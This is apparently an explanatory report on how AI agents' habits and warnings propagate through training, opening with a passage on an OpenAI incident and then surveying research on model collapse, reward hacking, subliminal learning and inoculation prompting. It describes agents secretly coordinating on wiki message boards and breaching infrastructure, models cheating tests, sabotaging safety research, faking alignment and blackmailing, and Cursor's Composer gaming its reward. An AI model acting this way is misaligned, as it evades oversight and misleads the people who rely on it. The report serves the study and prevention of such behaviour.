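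Poor communication explains the other missed signs at least as well. An internal team saw the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security fault, closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests. The failure is closer to Knight Capital's unread emails than to NASA's reviews, because the information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

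Seetharaman and Satter reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki messages for weeks without disclosing them, and that some investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The day after the story appeared, the company acknowledged that agents had used wikis as message boards and that such incidents required more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It also promised that within weeks it would have a framework for disclosing such behaviour (The Next Web, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

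### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents worked and isolated risky tests more strictly. These changes should make a similar board harder to build, although agents may find other places to write, as they did with the wikis.

In training, OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, such as a GO from a peer agent. These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, but the company has not yet published results showing that they prevent new boards.

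Instructions also seem to matter a great deal. OpenAI later gave models the ExploitGym tasks with the system prompt and surrounding software its customers use, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The test did not measure whether agents would still start or join a message board.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is based on a known incident, so the monitors may do less well with an unfamiliar one.

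The new rules for staff respond most directly to the decision of 27 June. In June, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rules, responders must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining which signs staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who may approve a restart.

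On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it, after locking away the weights. It also plans to filter model-generated training data more strictly for material that could reinforce bad behaviour. It has not said whether the filtering will exclude every run in which an agent used a message board, including runs that looked like ordinary successes.

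## Rare warnings lost when models train on their own outputs

Filtering a model's training data can remove warnings as well as bad habits. Suppose an agent prepares a release without a security scan, and the team cancels the release because an engineer spots a customer's password in the code at the last minute. The agent's report of this near miss may be the best reason in the store to run the scan, but it is one record among a thousand and belongs to a release that never went out. If the team trains its next model on these records, and each later model on records the previous one wrote, the report could disappear within a few generations.

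Early research on this problem studied general text and images rather than warnings. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described "model collapse", in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually come to reflect the original data less accurately. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated a new one for its successor, and the process repeated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled text about church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

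In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The experiment showed signs of both narrowing and error, as later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced.

Three kinds of error build up over the generations. A finite sample can miss a rare case by chance. A model may be too limited to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Training can also produce a poor fit even when the data are unlimited and the model could represent them. Shumailov and colleagues consider sampling the main source of error, and it is the easiest to calculate.

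### One warning in a thousand records

Suppose a store holds 1,000 records and one of them contains the warning. A model learns from the store and writes 1,000 new records, each of which repeats the warning with a probability of 1/1,000. The next model trains only on the new records. The chance that none of them contains the warning is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

For later generations, let qₖ be the chance that the warning is gone after k generations. The first new batch may contain no copies of the warning, one copy, or several, with an average of one. For the warning to be gone by generation k, the line of descendants from each of those copies must die out within the remaining k − 1 generations. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies gives

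qₖ = exp(qₖ₋₁ − 1), starting from q₁ = e⁻¹

| Generations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the warning is gone | 37% | 53% | 63% | 73% | 84% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) uses an equivalent recursion to show that the time it takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word appeared at the start. A warning with ten copies in the first store has only an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations, because the lines of descent from all ten copies have to die out.

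The average number of copies stays at one throughout. The 16% of cases where the warning survives ten generations have about six copies on average. An average over many models would therefore show no loss, even though most of the models had lost the warning completely. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) equates this process with genetic drift, in which a rare gene can vanish from a small population even though nothing selects against it.

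These figures assume pure resampling, in which each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, nobody keeps or adds other records, and every record is equally likely to be copied. A real language model may fail to learn a warning that appears only once in its training data, or may infer the hazard without the warning. The 84% therefore illustrates how quickly chance can remove a single record and is not a forecast for any actual system.

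### Keeping the original data

The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers rarely throw their old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. In a simple linear model, the error after n generations is

Replacing: C × n
Accumulating: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds C × π²/6

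Here C is the error of the first model, which depends on the noise in the data, the number of variables and the number of records. After ten generations, the error is 10C with replacement and about 1.55C with accumulation. Accumulation keeps the error lower because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so each new batch's noise has less influence than the last.

Experiments gave similar results. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, but not when the data accumulated. Image models trained on photographs of faces also did much better with accumulation. Even with accumulation, they still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate minor details such as glasses, so a limit on average error evidently does not protect every rare feature.

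In the release example, accumulation would keep the near-miss report in the data, but its share could still shrink. If each generation adds 1,000 records, there is about a 5% chance that no model repeats the report in ten generations, which would leave one copy among 11,000 records.

Researchers disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. Under one of them, any increase in error counts as collapse, even if the error later levels off. Under another, the error has to grow without limit.

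Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline in future models is unlikely. They calculate that if web-scale data followed the simple resampling model, people could train trillions of models before noticing the approach of total collapse. But they also expect that "real tail data and modes will be lost" and say that nobody knows how much or how fast. Both forecasts can be true because a single rare record can vanish in one generation while the rest of the data hardly changes.

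They call replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. This argument is weaker for a company's own records. A team that deletes old transcripts and retrains its agent every quarter on the last three months of runs comes close to the replacement design.

Later theory has mostly supported accumulation. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulation can prevent collapse for well-behaved models, but that some models collapse severely anyway. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a bell-shaped distribution in which each new batch mixes real and synthetic records that nobody can tell apart. If the old data are kept, any fixed share of real records, however small, eventually brings the estimates back to the truth. Recovery is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, when less than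 half of each batch is synthetic. Above half, recovery slows, and it can become arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero. A company whose agents write 95% of its records could wait a long time for its estimates to recover. The result covers only the average and spread of the data, so it does not guarantee that a particular warning survives.

### Filters that check the data

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, which can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that wrote them, despite having 50 times as much training data. When a perfect checker selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), training on checked synthetic data has in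 some settings worked better than training on the full set of human-written data.

A checker's limits matter more with each round of training. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. A second model then picked the most realistic 10% of its output for each digit, and the image model trained on those. After 40 rounds, its error score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly. But in their mathematical analysis, repeated filtering pulls a model towards the checker's assumptions, so early gains level off or reverse if the checker is biased. They attribute the levelling off in the digit experiment partly to the checker rejecting too many images that were hard to generate.

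In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that a narrow checker can bring back model collapse even when data accumulate. In their mathematical model, a hospital or bank keeps the synthetic records that most resemble its own data, and the variety of the records shrinks towards zero.

Their image experiments gave more mixed results. With a skewed reference set, three standard selection methods preserved less variety than random selection on one collection of images, but at least as much on the other two. Combining the references of ten data holders preserved the most variety on all three collections. A narrow checker can therefore cause collapse but doesn't always, and a broader one can reduce the risk.

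### Warnings that a filter removes every time

In an organization's records, the most common narrow check is whether a run succeeded. Warnings, objections and near-miss reports often appear in runs that someone cancelled, the agent abandoned or a customer rated poorly. A store that keeps only successful runs excludes these runs, however many there are.

Riis distinguishes this selection from drift and argues that its effect depends on what the next learner needs. Removing failed attempts helps a learner reproduce a finished proof or a software patch that passes its tests, but makes debugging and exploration harder to learn, because failed attempts show which paths lead nowhere. Riis proved these results for simple models that predict each word from the last few, not for large language models, but the argument does not depend on the type of model.

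A filter can do damage even if it excludes only some warnings. The table extends the earlier calculation to a filter that lets warnings through half as often as other records. Each generation still has 1,000 records and trains only on the one before it.

| Copies of the warning in the first store | Gone after ten generations, by chance alone | Gone after ten generations, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
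| 1 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 99% |
| 100 | Almost never | More than 90% |

If warnings are lost only by chance, one with a hundred copies is safe. With the filter, the expected number of copies roughly halves each generation, so even a hundred copies are usually gone after ten generations. Collecting more data therefore does little to prevent selective loss, though it works well against chance loss.

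A team can tell whether chance or a filter removed the warnings by repeating the sampling with a new random seed. Chance removes different records each time, so some of the missing warnings would come back, while a filter would remove the same records again. The team could also count the warnings immediately before and after the filter runs, which would catch the problem before any training.

Summaries can lose rare warnings in the same way. An agent that condenses a long run into a few lines will tend to record what it built and leave out an objection that did not change the result. If the team trains the next model on the summary, that model cannot learn from the objection.

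### Evidence that warnings shrink

There is direct evidence that summaries lose information, at least for rules. Agents that work for hours periodically replace their history with a summary to save space, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models over 1,323 episodes, using rules that the agents reliably obeyed while they could see them. After compaction, the agents broke the rules in 30% of episodes. They broke them 38% of the time when the summary left the rule out, and never when the summary kept it.

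The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organization's own policies as for general safety norms, probably because models' training already covers the general norms, while a company's policy exists only in its own text. The near-miss report about the password, like a company policy, exists only in its own text.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar bias in real conversations between users and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In a separate test on a coding benchmark, agents lost more rules as the number of compactions grew. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that summaries also drop side constraints, the conditions a user attaches to a task, and warns that agents may then skip a check the user required. That study used invented constraints, so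 it cannot show how often this happens in practice.

The evidence that repeated training makes warnings rarer is only indirect. None of the experiments on model collapse described here measured whether warnings, refusals or minority opinions become rarer over the generations. Shumailov and colleagues argue that unlikely events often concern marginalized groups, but they did not test this. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) found that models trained on their own text lose complex sentence structure while surface markers become more common. Such a model could still give a warning in simple sentences. The self-trained models that Shao and colleagues tested gradually became less safe, but that could have happened without any rare example disappearing from their data.

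Counting warnings may not be enough to detect the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image models on a mixture of real pictures and the models' own output, some of which was deliberately distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share and less typical images had moved into the category. Similarly, a model might advise people to "review security before release" as often as before but no longer mention that a release without a scan nearly exposed a password.

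Researchers could test much of this by planting known warnings in a store of agent runs, some once and others ten or a hundred times, and training several generations of models on it. One chain of models would train on all the runs, another on only the successful ones, and a third on a random selection the same size as the successful set. After each generation, the researchers would check whether agents still avoided the hazards described in the warnings. The difference between the second and third chains would measure how much is lost by keeping only successful runs, rather than by training on fewer runs.

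### Storing, repeating and testing warnings

The most reliable remedy is a protected store that keeps each warning in its original words, with its date, evidence and owner. Programs that summarize, merge or forget records should not be able to change the store, and it should include warnings from both successful and failed runs. Shumailov and colleagues similarly recommend preserving access to original data, although they mean human-written text in general.

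Chen tested a small version of this for rules in an agent's context. The software kept the rule outside the summary and added it back in full after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% in the main tests, though Chen also reports cases where it fails. Saving the full history to a file is a weaker substitute. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that it did not consistently work better than an ordinary summary. An archive helps only if the system retrieves the right part when it is needed. A system with thousands of stored warnings would have to select the relevant ones for each task, which reintroduces the weaknesses of retrieval by similarity.

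For training, the team should add the whole protected store to every new dataset, not just a random sample of old records. Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation and saw little decline in average performance, but a random 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including any particular warning.

Protecting warnings would also preserve those that are false or out of date, such as the robot agent's claim that a bottle could not be placed in a basket. A warning should therefore stay until new evidence contradicts it, and its owner needs a way to retire it when that happens.

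Oversampling, or repeating rare records in the training data, makes them much less likely to be lost by chance. If the team adds ten copies of the near-miss report from the protected store in every generation, resampling has about a 0.005% chance of missing it each time. If the team adds ten copies once and then trains only on model output, the chance of losing the report rises to 18% after ten generations. The success filter will also remove the copies if the team adds them before it runs.

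A team has to judge how many copies to add. A model trained on the same report many times may memorize its wording without learning to recognize the hazard in a new form. It may also become too cautious, much as Yu's model stopped completing some travel tasks after training on examples of what to avoid. Nobody has published a comparable test of oversampled warnings, so the team would have to increase the number gradually and watch for both problems.

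Tests can show whether a warning still affects what a new model does. For each known hazard, the team would give the model a task in which the hazard is present but the instructions do not mention it. In the release example, the code would contain a password and the scanner would be slow. A model that releases the code fails, even if it can recite the near-miss report. The team should also include similar tasks without the hazard, to catch a model that refuses every release. It should vary the details so that later models cannot pass by memorizing the test.

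Each hazard would need many test runs. A model that misses a hazard 5% of the time has a better than even chance of passing ten runs in a row, and it takes about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testing with an empty memory would show whether the warning is in the weights, but testing with the agent's usual memory matters more for deciding whether to use the agent, because it would show whether the whole system is safe.

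These tests cover only hazards that somebody has recorded. Knight Capital's staff could look back at the 97 emails after the incident, but nobody can build a test from a warning that a filter deleted before anyone read it. Someone therefore has to search the cancelled, failed and poorly rated runs for warnings before the filter discards them.

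## Successor models that pick up an organization's habits from its traces

A model can learn a bad habit from its training data even if a filter has removed every run in which an agent took the shortcut. Suppose a team's agents often skip the security scan, so the team trains its next model only on releases that included one. The records of those releases still contain the agents' reasoning, and several experiments suggest that a model can pick up a shortcut from reasoning that led to the right action.

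### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that came with several tests, one of them wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, but a model can cheat by adding a special case that returns 20 for those numbers.

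Azarbal and colleagues built their training data in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They generated ten answers to each problem, discarded those that cheated, and kept one of the honest ones. A second model judged the answers, and the researchers removed two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
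3. They trained the model on these answers but deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, the model cheated less than before. Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats with the instruction. That comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because a model trained with the instruction beside every cheat may learn to cheat only when told to.

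The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each answer. Of the 146 answers, half had reasoning that mentioned the tests, 32% had reasoning that included an intention to pass them, and 20% had reasoning that noted a test was wrong. In the smallest-number problem, the reasoning raised the option of adding "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", but the final program was correct. This kind of reasoning is a response to the instruction when the instruction is present, so training without it teaches the model to reason about cheating when nobody has brought it up.

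Training on the same 146 answers also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated a lot to begin with, and the training made them cheat less. All of these models cheated more than they did after training with the instruction left in. A team whose agents already skip most scans might therefore see some improvement from training on compliant releases, but less than if it had left the instruction in.

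The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Nobody ran the most direct test of the explanation, which would be to train a model on the programs without the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

In the release example, the instruction would be something like "get this out by 6 p.m. whatever it takes". Agents under that pressure might consider postponing the scan, then run the scan anyway. If the training data include their reasoning but not the deadline, the new model may learn to consider postponing scans even when there is no deadline. A memory note that leaves out the deadline causes a similar problem.

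### Traits passed on through numbers

Reasoning about tests is visible in the data, but a model can also pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

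The effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. The theoretical argument for this condition is that imitating the teacher's outputs pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's. In a simplified version, both models start with weights θ, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. With a squared-error loss, one training step of size α changes the student's weights by

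Δ = αJᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = α‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step can never move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves the student towards it, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its J also differs and the result no longer holds.

This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Nief and colleagues found that the size depends heavily on how the student is trained. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the effect was strongest when the added set was of medium size. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt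 as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training.

A company could easily meet the conditions for this effect, even though these results make it look fragile. It might train each new agent from the same base model as the last, use LoRA to save money, and give every agent the same system prompt. Nief and colleagues' finding also covers only models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them for customers.

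### Agent runs without the harmful actions

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tried a similar experiment with an agent's habits. They trained a small Llama model to delete files and close accounts, then gave it safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They threw out every run that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete" and "purge". One surviving run contained just an instruction to record load-test results with the reporting tool. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the surviving runs.

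The researchers tested this student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in a simulated environment where its actions took effect. The student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had the same training tasks but used reversible actions such as archiving a file, did so in 11.2% of runs.

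A second model checked the filtered runs for any hint of deletion and removed only one of 1,200, and the habit did not weaken. Dang and colleagues could not establish what transmitted it. The original filter may have been partly responsible. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's runs but almost none of the control teachers', so the remaining runs came from an unusual selection of tasks, which an inspector reading one run at a time would not notice. But the habit also passed between larger models whose runs the filter mostly kept, so a skewed selection cannot be the whole explanation.

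The students mostly obeyed explicit rules. When the instructions forbade destruction, for example because of a legal hold, students broke the rule in at most 3% of cases in nearly every setting. A successor model that had learned to skip scans might therefore still run one if its instructions clearly required it, but skip it if the instructions left room for judgment.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) removed harmful steps from runs instead of discarding whole runs. In one run, an agent analysing students' work also slowed down an unrelated program on the same computer. A model cut that step and two suspicious ones before it. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 on about 1,000 runs of each kind and then tested whether Llama would leak confidential information in a fictional workplace.

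| Training data | Share of tests in which the model leaked |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful runs, complete | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. But runs that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start account for more than half of the increase, so the harmful instructions behind the other runs explain only about 9 points. Dixit also used only one prompt for the leaking test, and the trained models showed no scheming on several other tests, so the result may be specific to that scenario.

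Both studies used LoRA, so neither shows whether a habit would survive when a company trains all of a model's weights. Something besides the effect in the number experiments probably contributes to the transfer, because Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the model family in which Dang and colleagues found their strongest results. A student can imitate the tool choices, order of steps and phrasing of plans in an agent's run. Dixit's comparison suggests that a team with drifted runs would be safer collecting new runs from agents with good instructions than cleaning up the old ones.

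### When training rewards the shortcut

A real organization's filter will probably miss some shortcuts. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what other harmful behavior can follow if training rewards such shortcuts. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team used reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests a model could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training.

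The researchers' most reliable remedy was to add an instruction during training saying that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the other misconduct. One version of the instruction, which Jose and Stastny reused, was "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". This wording explains the cheating in a way that applies only to the task at hand, so learning to cheat is less likely to make the model untrustworthy in general.

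Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 and 103 coding problems. Models that learned to cheat without the instruction became more willing to do things such as blackmail people or frame a colleague. Models that had the instruction scored about the same as models that never cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that this kind of instruction can also limit the cheating itself. Two Qwen models cheated nearly all the time when training included a hint about the tests, and hardly ever after the researchers removed it. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

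Azarbal and colleagues removed an instruction that explained the model's reasoning, and cheating increased. Inoculation prompting does nearly the reverse by adding an instruction that explains the cheating, which keeps the harm from spreading. This suggests that an organization's training examples should keep the circumstances of each run, such as "the scanner is broken and the security lead has approved tonight's release". The experiments used permissions that the researchers made up, and none tested whether a true record of an exception works as well.

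Training on small shortcuts can also lead to more serious cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm, and their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which makes this kind of spread easier. The spread also depends on the base model. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A company that changes its base model therefore cannot assume that a habit will spread as little as before.

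### Safety lost through self-training

A model can also become less safe even when its training data contain no shortcut to copy. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on tasks that the models had generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. In another, AgentGen, it creates simulated environments and planning tasks for an agent.

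All of these models gave a smaller share of safe responses after self-training. Shao and colleagues trained two Qwen models with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and gave them a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses drifted down during training. The researchers also tested SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. It refused harmful requests and avoided phishing websites before self-training, but carried out the requests and clicked on the sites afterwards.

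Shao and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, not with a copy trained on an equal number of human-written problems, so their results do not show that self-generated tasks are worse than other narrow training. Earlier research cited by Dixit found that even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and the public tool-use examples in Dixit's table had a small effect of this kind. An organization that repeatedly trains a model on its own routine work should therefore expect some weakening too, even if every run followed the procedure.

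### Teaching the reasons

Training can also spread good conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model had always behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%.

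They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and follow established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The rate fell to about 3%. Azarbal and colleagues used the same method, but with a bad instruction instead of a good one. In both cases, the final actions in the training data were acceptable, and the model seems to have learned the reasoning that the removed instruction had prompted.

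Training on different material worked at least as well. A dataset in which Claude advised users facing ethical problems reduced misconduct in the dilemmas to roughly zero, with a small fraction of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% when the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those values and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

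Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Jose and Stastny's other experiment suggests that documents alone would not limit the resulting harm. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can give a model a new association but do not easily replace an existing one, in this case between cheating and bad conduct.

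Better results on one test also do not guarantee better conduct elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude directly on dilemmas like those in the test, it did better on the test but not on separate audits. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. Lindsey also reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A filter that looks for suspicious reasoning in agents' runs could then have less written reasoning to check, even though the runs might still carry the habit.

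A team could add documents to its training data that explain why the scan exists, including the near-miss report about the customer's password. Kutasov and colleagues' results are a good reason to try this. The explanations would probably not be enough if the same training also rewarded agents for finishing releases quickly without checking for a scan.

### A memory note and a habit in the weights

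The two ways of carrying a practice forward require quite different work from an engineer who wants to get rid of it.

| Task | Memory note | Habit in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | Search the store and read the text | Give the model tasks in which it could take the shortcut |
| Date it | Read the timestamp | Test saved versions of the model to see when the habit appeared |
| Find its source | Follow the link to the original run, if there is one | Train again without the suspected runs and compare |
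| Limit it | Restrict the note to certain tasks | State the rule explicitly in the agent's instructions |
| Remove it | Delete the note and whatever agents derived from it | Return to an earlier version, or train the habit away |

All the methods in the right-hand column are slower, and some can mislead. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that a habit may appear only under the system prompt used in training, so an engineer who tests the model with a different prompt could miss it. Returning to an earlier version discards everything useful the model has learned since. Training the habit away can produce good test results but leave the behaviour unchanged elsewhere, as Anthropic found with its dilemmas.

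A habit in the weights has the practical advantage that the team knows when to test the model. A model changes only when somebody trains it, while an agent can write a bad note in any session. If the new model fails, the team can keep using the old one.

Agents' memory and the model they run on can also each restore a habit that was removed from the other. If a team clears its agents' memory but keeps a model that tends to skip scans, the agents will soon produce new records of skipped scans. If it replaces the model but keeps the memory, the new model will find the old notes. OpenAI's agents started a new message board after staff had erased the old one, and training may have been part of the reason.

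### Training on customers' runs

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, already trains a model on its customers' work. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It runs a set of tests before releasing the new version. A full cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a comparison run with users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

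Composer also learned two shortcuts. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer therefore learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, since it would then never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

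Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because real users are trying to get something done. This is convincing for code that doesn't work but less so for a skipped scan, since a user who needs a fix by 6 p.m. may be pleased with the result and leave the code in place. The shortcut would then count as a success under both published measures.

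The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, whose coding patterns may differ from the general ones. Such a model could usefully learn a team's naming conventions and preferred libraries, but it could also learn the team's habit of never waiting for the scanner. The post describes checks for declines in the model's performance, but none that would distinguish an organization's rules from its habits.

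After the July incident, OpenAI plans to filter model-generated training data more strictly. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both the old and new models on ambiguous tasks in addition to filtering, because their filtered runs looked harmless on every check. A team that retrains every quarter would test both models on a set of releases in which nothing stops the agent from skipping the scan. A company that releases a model every five hours would need to automate such tests.

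### An experiment on real traces

None of these studies trained several generations of models on one organization's real runs. Dang and colleagues trained one teacher model to have a habit, then passed it to one student. Shao and colleagues followed models through many updates, but on tasks the models had invented. Cursor has the data and has trained many successive versions, but it has not published a measurement of whether they inherit its customers' departures from procedure.

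Researchers could start with a company where a practice had clearly drifted, such as one whose agents had begun to skip a required scan. They would train copies of one model on different selections of its records, with the same number of runs in each:

- all the releases
- only the releases that included a scan
- the same compliant releases, with the original instructions, deadlines and approved exceptions attached
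- releases from before the practice drifted

Each new model would handle another batch of releases in a copy of the company's systems, and the researchers would train its successor on those runs. After each generation, they would clear the memory and count how often the model skipped the scan when it had plenty of time, when it faced a deadline, and when its instructions plainly required a scan.

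If models trained on compliant releases skipped more scans than models trained on releases from before the drift, the habit would probably have passed through the filter. The comparison would be imperfect because older releases also involve older software. If attaching the original circumstances reduced the skipping, missing context would be at least part of the cause, and the company could use this remedy immediately.

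The experiment would need many repetitions. Three of Dang and colleagues' student models, trained in the same way but with different random seeds, chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of single-step tasks. If results varied that much in every group, researchers would need about 26 chains of models per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. With four groups and three generations, they would have to train 312 models. This would be expensive with a leading model but feasible with a small one, since all of Dang and colleagues' experiments together take about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.
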